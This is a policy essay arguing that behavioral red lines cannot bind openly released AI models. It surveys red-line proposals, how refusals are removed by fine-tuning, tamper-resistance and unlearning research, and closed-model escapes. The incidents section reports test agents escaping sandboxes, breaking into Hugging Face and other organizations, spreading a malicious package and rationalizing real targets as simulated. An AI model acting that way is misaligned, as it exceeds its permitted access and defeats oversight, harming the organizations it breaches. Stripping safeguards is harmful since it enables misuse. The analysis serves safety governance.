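# Why behavioral red lines on AI systems cannot bind openly released models

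## What red lines for AI forbid, and what it means to release a model openly

In AI policy, a red line is a limit meant to hold under all circumstances, whatever the benefit of crossing it. The best-known proposals would forbid AI systems from helping to build weapons of mass destruction, copying themselves without permission, or carrying out large cyberattacks. For now, mostly the developers of AI models enforce such limits. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter and monitor what customers do with it. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads a model can run it where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it to stop refusing. How far a red line still applies to such a model depends on what the line forbids, and the published lists differ on that more than their headings suggest.

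### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

On 10 and 11 March 2024 a group of scientists and governance experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that had begun at Ditchley Park in the UK the previous October. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories expected to extend at later meetings:

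- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The line covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
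- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The red line against deception protects the other red lines, because a regulator who tests a system for the ability to copy itself learns little if the system can hide that ability during the test.

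The signatories also proposed a plan for enforcing the five lines. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that officials would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. In 2024, then, the signatories addressed distribution as a matter of enforcement, and none of the five lines mentions it.

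Eighteen months later, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, a much broader group took up the idea. Two civil society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations have signed. The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The appeal includes no specific prohibition. The organizers give examples only in an accompanying Q&A, updated in 2026, where they add that the campaign endorses none of them in particular. Scientists and diplomats would have to settle the definitions.

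The organizers divide their examples into lines on uses, which limit how people and organizations may use AI, and lines on behaviors. The lines on uses would forbid AI from making nuclear launch decisions and ban weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They would also prohibit mass surveillance, social scoring, AI that poses as a human, child sexual abuse material, hidden manipulation of children, and the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts. The lines on behaviors cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication, and include a "termination principle" against systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them.

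### Four things a prohibition can be about

The division into uses and behaviors is too coarse for openly released models. A prohibition on AI can have any of four objects.

A red line can apply to a system's behavior, meaning what the system does or helps with while it runs. For example, a rule might forbid a model from explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The model breaches this rule when it gives the explanation.

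A red line can restrict how a person uses an AI system. The law then applies to the person who asks for the explanation or acts on it, much as it applies to the owner of a car or a chemistry set.

A red line can limit capability, meaning what a system could do if someone tried to make it do so. A model breaches such a limit during training, even if no one ever uses it afterward. A model that refuses every request about pathogens satisfies a limit on behavior but may still violate a limit on capability.

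A red line can also apply to release, which means making a model available, particularly by publishing it for download. Only the publisher can break this rule, and only once for each model.

The table sorts the wording of the red lines by these objects. The 2024 column lists the Beijing lines, and the 2026 column lists the examples that the Global Call's organizers classify as behaviors.

| Subject | 2024 wording | Object | 2026 wording | Object |
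|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | "able to copy or improve itself" | Capability | "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" | Capability |
| Weapons | "substantially increase the ability of actors" | Behavior | "deployment of AI systems that facilitate" such weapons | Deployment, judged by behavior |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" | Capability | "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" | Release, judged by capability |
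| Power seeking | "take actions" | Behavior | none | |
| Deception | "able to consistently cause" misunderstanding | Capability | none | |
| Shutdown | none | | "cannot be immediately terminated" | Capability |

Three of the five Beijing lines therefore limit what a system can do. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, by the research organization FAR.AI, went further and summarized the whole list as a ban on developing systems that can do these things. The organizers of the Global Call also blur the distinction between behavior and capability when they explain behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities.

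Whether a system is "able" to execute cyberattacks depends on what "system" means. If it means the model together with the filters and access checks around it, then a service that reliably blocks cyberattacks is not able to execute them, and good safeguards are enough to respect the red line. If it means the trained model alone, safeguards do not count, and a developer can comply only by never creating the ability. The Beijing signatories did not choose between these readings. The choice may make little practical difference for a model that customers reach only through a company's service, but for a downloaded model it determines whether the developer has complied.

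The cyber example in the Global Call comes closest to a rule about publication. It would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The organizers say this should cover at least mass social-engineering attacks that novices could launch to steal login details, fully autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They do not define "uncontrolled". Publishing a model with no conditions attached would seem to be a clear case, but an agent escaping from a test could also count.

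"Deployment", the key word in the weapons example, is no clearer. In ordinary industry usage, deploying a model means putting it into service. A developer that posts a model online but runs no service of its own has either deployed nothing or made deployment possible for everybody, and the example fits both readings. The termination principle is similarly ambiguous. The owner of a computer can always stop a model running on it, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot stop the copies that other people run. Whether such a model "cannot be immediately terminated" therefore depends on who must be able to terminate it.

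### What governments and companies have agreed

So far, states have found it easiest to agree on rules for how AI is used. The organizers of the Global Call cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, in which all 193 member states called for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. They also cite the 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese heads of state that humans, not AI, must control decisions about nuclear weapons. Both apply to institutions, which governments already know how to regulate, and neither depends on how a developer trained a model.

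The commitments on dangerous capabilities come from companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Several of them had already published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of models above a critical level of cyber-offense capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The pledge is voluntary, and the Global Call's organizers note that the companies would still have to harmonize their definitions of critical capability. The pledge also permits very capable models as long as the mitigations are adequate, so its strength depends on those safeguards.

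The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, are now holding talks on AI but have agreed on no red line for what AI systems may do beyond the nuclear understanding. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held a first exchange during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as candid and constructive. Xi visited Washington later that month. According to official statements from both capitals, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a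 channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit nevertheless ended without a formal agreement on AI.

An incident channel is a way to report that something has gone wrong, and it does not forbid anything. As of mid-November, public statements had not revealed who would staff this one or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives an early list of topics for the November session. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control, and a shared red line would need the same definitions. Then they would have to decide which incidents to report,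 how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, according to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that on the same day Trump vowed before the other leaders to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Trump also told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Its headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"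 for AI at Third Summit* (2026), presents the remark as an agreement, but the Chinese account records no agreement on guardrails.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue planned for November took place. As late as 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the next round was set for that month. As of early December, the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026 had not passed, but neither the September statements nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains a prohibition of the kind proposed in the Call. Its organizers had also outlined a more modest outcome for the year, in which a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states would only start treaty negotiations.

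Release has begun to come up in these exchanges, but only as the deadline for a developer's testing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to compare practices for evaluating advanced models "before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri likewise proposed in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Used this way, "release" covers two quite different events, opening a service that runs a model and giving away the model itself.

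### What a developer hands over

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. To produce text, the program turns the words so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Everything the model has learned, from grammar to virology, is in the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on an ordinary external drive. The largest published models have a trillion weights or more, and running them takes a server with several specialized chips, which anyone can rent.

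Training sets the weights by small corrections. The developer shows the model an example, computes an error *L* that measures how far the output was from the wanted one, and shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how the error changes as that weight changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. In the first phase of training, which is by far the longest, the examples are enormous amounts of text and the desired output is the next word. After this phase alone, a model will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one.

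Models learn to refuse in a later phase of training. The developer collects dangerous requests, pairs them with polite refusals or rates the model's own answers to them, and further corrects the weights until the model is likely to refuse. This trained refusal makes certain answers less likely but does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to produce them. The corrections change the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so the developer has no separate refusal component to lock before releasing the model.

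Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It uses the same procedure as the earlier training, but a different person may run it, or it may serve a different purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own style of discharge letter. Nothing in the procedure restricts who chooses the examples, so someone who wants the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse can choose examples that train it to answer.

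Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Every request and answer passes through those machines, so the developer can filter both, keep records, check who the customer is and close an account. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the training examples pass through the developer's systems, where staff or software can inspect them.

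Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The download includes the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but not the developer's filters, records and account checks. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and many businesses that build on the model will want to use it, but whoever runs the model decides whether to turn it on.

Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, although news reports often use them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, and with permission to study, change and share it. For a model, the equivalent of source code would include the training data and training code, which others could use to examine how the model was made and to rebuild it. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the data, and some attach licences that restrict use. The difference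 matters little for red lines, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

A developer can support red lines and also publish its models' weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the Global Call, has published the weights of many of its GLM models.

Publishing a model's weights is the one step its developer cannot undo. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can replace the model overnight, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, delete the old one from its own page, and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but none of this affects the copies on private disks. Those copies run without any connection to the developer, who can neither correct them nor tell where they are. An old model does matter less as newer ones overtake it and defenders adapt.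 But if testers find a month after publication that a model can do something on one of the red-line lists, everyone who downloaded it during that month still has it.

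## The argument, and what it means for a red line to bind

The claim that a red line fails to bind an openly released model must mean more than that someone might cross it. Many laws work well even though some people break them every day, and most people who download a model presumably have no dangerous use for it.

### Two senses of "bind"

A red line binds someone who has a duty to keep it, is able to keep it, and leaves enough evidence for others to discover a breach. A speed limit binds drivers in this sense because the law requires them to obey it, they can brake, and police cameras can record them speeding. The limit still binds drivers who speed, since all three conditions apply to them too.

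In a stronger sense, a line binds only if nobody can cross it. Some trucks have a governor, a device that cuts the fuel at a set speed, so the driver can't go faster unless someone disconnects it.

The published red lines use both senses. The Beijing formula, "No AI system should be able to", describes an impossibility without naming anyone who must bring it about. A later statement from the same series of meetings, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, places the duty on developers of the most advanced systems, who must demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross the lines. The Beijing signatories had also suggested a sanction on states, under which access to global markets would depend on whether a country's own rules met the shared standard.

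The weaker sense is the fairer test because it allows for a difference between open and closed models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that attackers still talk closed models out of their refusals at a high rate. In the stronger sense, then, red lines bind no current model, whether or not it is openly released. Under the weaker sense, the argument is about what would happen if governments turned the red lines into law, because most of developers' current duties are voluntary promises.

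### The argument in seven premises

1. Whoever controls a system's behavior is the one who keeps a behavioral red line.
2. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over its behavior.
3. Anyone with modest skill can cheaply remove the safeguards that remain in the weights.
4. Nobody else is both obliged and able to keep the line wherever copies run.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

Therefore a behavioral red line does not bind a released model.

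6. Governments must prevent the harms that the red lines describe, and punishing people afterward is not enough.
7. Limiting release would prevent those harms at an acceptable cost.

Therefore red lines must become limits on release.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the developer cannot enforce the red line. Premise 3 rules out the model continuing to refuse no matter who runs it. Premise 4 rules out a hosting company, a regulator or the owner of the computer enforcing the line in the developer's place, and premise 5 rules out the developer taking the model back. If premise 3, 4 or 5 is false, the first conclusion fails or applies only to some models or some copies.

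The second conclusion depends on a judgment about policy, so someone can accept the first conclusion without accepting the second. A government might decide that criminal law deals well enough with the few people who misuse open models, or that restricting the models would harm research too much. It might also forbid developers from training any model with the dangerous ability, even for private use. Premises 3, 4, 6 and 7 each depend on a good deal of evidence, while premises 1 and 2 depend mostly on what "control" means.

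### Who keeps a line on behavior

The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines as covering harmful uses of AI by humans and harmful autonomous behavior by AI systems. A court can fine or imprison the human but not the model. Premise 1 is only that, to bind anyone, a red line on a system's behavior has to bind a person or company that can change that behavior by retraining the model, blocking its outputs or switching it off.

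Control over a model is often shared. When a bank builds a customer assistant on a closed model, the bank writes the assistant's instructions, its customers write the questions, and the developer trains and runs the model. The developer has final control because it can override the bank's instructions or cut off its access. If the bank instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the bank has final control.

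Premise 1 has one exception. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more contagious won't explain it, whoever runs the model, so the developer can keep that red line without controlling the model after release. Some developers try to achieve this by removing dangerous texts from the training data. If that works, and if nobody can easily teach the model what it missed, a red line can hold after release. But it then holds because the model lacks the ability, so premise 1 applies only to models that have a dangerous ability and refrain from using it.

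### What the developer loses at publication

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access to a model, from no outside access, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to publication of the model with its training data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, places the decisive boundary where the weights become public, because the developer can no longer intervene after that.

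*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what open models do after someone removes their safeguards, sorts safeguards by how much control over the model's surroundings they require. Trained refusal requires no such control after training, so it is the only safeguard that remains intact when someone downloads the model. The table compares the main safeguards before and after release.

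| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can verify customers and reserve risky functions for those it has vetted | None on a download that is open to all; a company that hosts the model may check its own customers |
| Input and output filters | They run on the developer's machines, and customers can't switch them off | The developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it |
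| Monitoring | The developer can search its records for patterns of misuse | The developer has no records of private use; researchers can sometimes trace a modified model to its origin |
| Suspension | The developer can close an account or withdraw the model | The developer and hosting sites can stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Later correction | One update reaches every customer | The developer can offer a better version, which users may ignore |
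| Trained refusal | It works alongside all the other safeguards | It comes with the weights, and whoever has them can try to train it away |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the row on later correction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could only publish a better one and hope that people switched.

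Some measures in the right-hand column are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that published filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give businesses something to build into their products. Halting downloads slows a model's spread, and releasing a safer replacement makes it obsolete sooner. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider removing a model from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer may also offer its open-weight model as a service and keep every safeguard in the middle column, but customers who dislike those safeguards can download the model instead.

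Premise 2 is therefore too strong if "control" includes any influence over how people use the model, because a developer keeps a good deal of influence over the majority, who run the model as released. But the developer can no longer decide what a given copy does for someone determined to misuse it. That person matters more than the majority for a rule against helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and premise 2 is true in this narrower sense of "control".

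### Three people and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model that is capable of explaining how to make a virus more contagious but always refuses to, and then publishes the weights. A modifier who has never met the developer fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals and posts the result under a new name. A user downloads the modified model, asks for the explanation and gets it. Which of the three crossed the red line depends on what the line prohibits.

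If the line is about behavior, the breach occurs when the modified model answers. The developer's own model never gave such an answer, and the developer has no way of learning that another version did. The modifier made the answer possible but may never have asked a dangerous question. Reposting the model may or may not count as deploying a system that facilitates weapons, in the wording of the Global Call's example. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should answer for a model that someone has modified to do harm. The user controlled the model when the breach occurred, so by premise 1 the user had to keep the line. But the user wanted the explanation, so giving the user the duty to make sure that the model refuses offers very little protection.

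When a red line restricts use, the user crosses it, and so does the modifier if the law covers people who supply the means. Such a law can bind the user in the weaker sense, since the user has a duty and could have chosen not to ask. But the breach is hard to discover, because the only record of the conversation is on the user's own computer.

Under a red line on capability that applies to the trained model alone, the developer crossed the line during training, before the modifier or the user was involved. The model's perfect refusals don't change that, and the modifier only removed a restraint. If the developer's model had contained no knowledge of viruses and the modifier had added it by training on scientific papers, the modifier would have crossed the line instead.

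Whether a developer complies with a red line on release depends on how the authorities measure danger. If they test the model as published, the developer has complied, because the model refuses perfectly, and whoever modified it and published the more dangerous version is in breach. If they test worst-case capability, meaning the most dangerous performance a capable outsider could get by modifying the weights, the developer was in breach on the day of publication. The choice of test therefore decides whether the duty falls on an identifiable company or on someone who may be posting anonymously from another country.

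The example gives the argument much of its appeal. Under a line on capability, or a line on release that counts worst-case performance, an identifiable company is in breach before anyone has been harmed. Under a line on behavior or use, the authorities have to wait until someone misuses the model and then find that person. But the example also raises the main objection to the stricter lines, which is that the developer would be in breach even if no one ever modified or misused the model, and even if thousands of laboratories had used it to develop vaccines. Premise 7 concerns whether that result is acceptable.

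### The comparison with closed models

Critics of restrictions reply that closed models are not bound either. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points to the fine-tuning services that developers sell. He cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who compromised the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by training it on as few as ten hostile examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The same method worked on the open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting weights does not fix the more fundamental weakness, and he would rather build controls into the chips that run AI models.

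Gomes is right that keeping a model closed does not make its refusals harder to train away. But the developer of a closed model has other ways to enforce the red line. It can inspect the hostile examples, which arrive on its machines. The fine-tuned model stays there too, so the developer can filter its answers, watch how the customer uses it and delete it. Inspection alone won't catch every attack, since Casper and colleagues note that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Output filters work regardless of how the refusals were lost. Fine-tuning therefore changes only one of the safeguards in the table when the model is closed, but removes the last one when the model has been downloaded.

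The events of summer 2026 are harder to answer because closed models escaped their own developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with reduced safeguards and on machines meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mostly on an unreleased research model got around the isolation and used a software package server as a message board to share their discoveries. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for solutions to the test.

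OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

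Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a third set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorized actions online.

In all these tests, the people in charge had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incidents are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get a closed model to do. The damage the two companies described also probably falls short of the serious financial losses in the Beijing line on cyberattacks. But the incidents do show how useful a developer's control is when its other safeguards are off.

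The companies stopped the activity quickly once they understood what was happening. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and started notifying the affected organizations four days later. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI began shutting down its test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert led it to the agents, and later quarantined the research model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI knew which model it was by 20 July because it had records of what its agents had done.

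Both companies, however, were slow to understand what had happened. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In early July the company rebuilt the package server after an outage, and the agents regained internet access the day it finished. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI connected its agents to it. Anthropic took longer still. The earliest of its three cases dated from April, and in August it discovered a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed.

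Correction has also been partial. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments. In September, after examining the records more closely, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that their targets were real and by pursuing the task recklessly. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a model on general sale, would have blocked the three main attacks. One new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst of them because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

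The reply to the critics therefore works for the weaker sense of "bind" but not the stronger one. If red lines had been law, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have had a duty, the means to fulfill it (a properly isolated test environment) and records that could establish a breach. None of that undid the break-ins or made the companies notice them in time. A closed developer can shorten a breach and make the next one less likely, which is better than having no developer in control. But a government that wants to prevent even a single catastrophic attack can't rely on that.

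The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model poses much the same problem as a published one, though a thief is less likely to share it widely.

OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. If someone ran such a model on a private server and it broke into a company, the model's publisher would receive no alert, have no records to search and have no way to stop the run.

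## Safeguards inside the weights: how easily they are removed and whether they can be made to last

Premise 3 is that anyone with modest skill can cheaply remove trained refusal, the one safeguard that comes with a downloaded model. If that were false, a developer could build a behavioral red line into the weights, and it would still work on a stranger's computer without anyone enforcing it.

### What refusal training leaves in place

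Refusal training can leave dangerous knowledge in place because the developer adjusts the weights based only on what the model writes. Suppose two models both refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious, but only one has learned how. Both get the top score, so the training does nothing to remove the knowledge from the model that has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description by Jain and colleagues of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A hidden ability returns after only a few examples when later training requires it.

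Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack used ten examples and cost 20 cents, but the models it worked on are long obsolete. Its low cost also doesn't measure how dangerous a model becomes once its refusals are gone.

To measure that, researchers at FAR.AI built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and tried it on ten models from two families. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers tested each model before and after removing its safeguards, and took two measurements each time. The first was accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The second was the compliance rate, the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests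 that the model answered. Multiplying the two gives a rough score for the help a malicious person could get:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this score after removal and the score before it.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped ones answered up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95%, the score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy, and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for one with 85% accuracy. The gap widens with size because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to block. The measured gaps followed this pattern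 in both families.

With their safeguards intact, the models scored roughly the same at every size, because the larger ones also refused more reliably. This finding is more awkward for regulators, because a tester who examined only the published versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between a model that fits on a phone and one that needs a server.

The score is a crude measure. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-way multiple-choice questions right, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The smallest Llama's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge. Correcting for guessing would lower the small models' scores proportionally more than the large models' scores, so the widening would probably remain. The score also doesn't show whether a model that answers harmless questions correctly can give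 usable help with a weapon.

Removing the safeguards took few resources at every model size. With the toolkit, a single server with eight specialized chips can process models of up to about 300 billion weights, and the 405-billion-weight Llama needed only some extra preparation. One removal method made the models noticeably worse at answering harmless trivia questions, though the larger models declined less. Another left the quality of their answers almost unchanged.

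Not everyone who wants a model without safeguards needs the skill to make one. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Premise 3 is therefore true of ordinary refusal training in the models that researchers have tested publicly, and "modest skill" may overstate what a user needs.

### Training a model to resist tampering

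The Llama and Qwen models had only ordinary safeguards, and a developer might do better by preparing for attempts to remove them. No defense inside the weights can be absolute, because a person with enough examples and computing power can train any model to do anything that models of its kind can do. Someone with unlimited resources could also train a new model from scratch. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore describes the aim of tamper-resistant training as raising the effort needed to remove the safeguard, so that it is closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

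One common approach is to rehearse the attack during training. The developer repeatedly simulates a hostile modification, checks how dangerous the modified model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same modification would achieve less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *θ* that make this sum small:

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* · *H*(*A*(*θ*))

Here *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *A*(*θ*) is the weights after the simulated attack, *H* measures how well the attacked model performs harmful tasks, and *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. *A* is the weak point, because the training protects the model against the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and whoever downloads the weights can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues criticize several published methods for training against only a narrow class of attacks.

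Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning have performed poorly in outside tests. Researchers usually measure a safeguard by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands, where one step is a single update to the weights from a small batch of examples. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers attacked the same kinds of defenses, the best lasted several hundred steps and many failed within dozens. Part of the difference comes from how the attacker sets up the training, since a defense that withstands one configuration may fail against a slightly different one. Defenses that did withstand repeated attacks usually left the model with much less general knowledge and fluency.

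Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to settle such disputes with a common test. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each, searching automatically for the most effective settings, and then extended the experiments to models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering, tested using the weights those researchers had published. An automatic grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. On all 21 models, including the hardened ones, the most effective attack scored above 0.74.

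Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but were too incompetent to be much use. The condition makes their result much stronger than a count of lost refusals, though the grader still judges whether an answer is convincing, not whether it would work in a laboratory.

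In May 2026 *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion that its title states.

These are failures of particular methods, and better methods may follow. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, running the defensive training for much longer, or starting it during the first phase of training instead of at the end. They also acknowledge that methods applied to a finished model may have fundamental limits. Some researchers hope for mathematical guarantees of a model's safety, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has demonstrated these at the scale of leading models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that urges developers to build safeguards into the models they publish, calls the available approaches promising but early-stage.

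### Unlearning

If refusals fail because the knowledge remains in the model, a developer might try to delete that knowledge, an approach called machine unlearning. Typically, the developer collects one set of texts about the dangerous subject and another about other subjects, then trains the finished model to perform badly on the first set while keeping its performance on the second.

Deleting a fact from a model is much harder than deleting a file, since no single weight contains it. Training a model to forget, called unlearning, is judged by the model's behavior, and a model can do badly on dangerous texts either because the knowledge is gone or because the model can no longer access it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has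 undone leading methods. The model can hardly have relearned the subject from those examples, so the knowledge was probably still there.

Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods in earlier comparisons, scrambles the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to models with 6.9 billion weights, and it worked well as long as nobody changed the weights. But the protection quickly disappeared when they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might when adapting a model to its own use. Since ordinary training can remove this safeguard by accident, it won't withstand someone who is trying to remove it.

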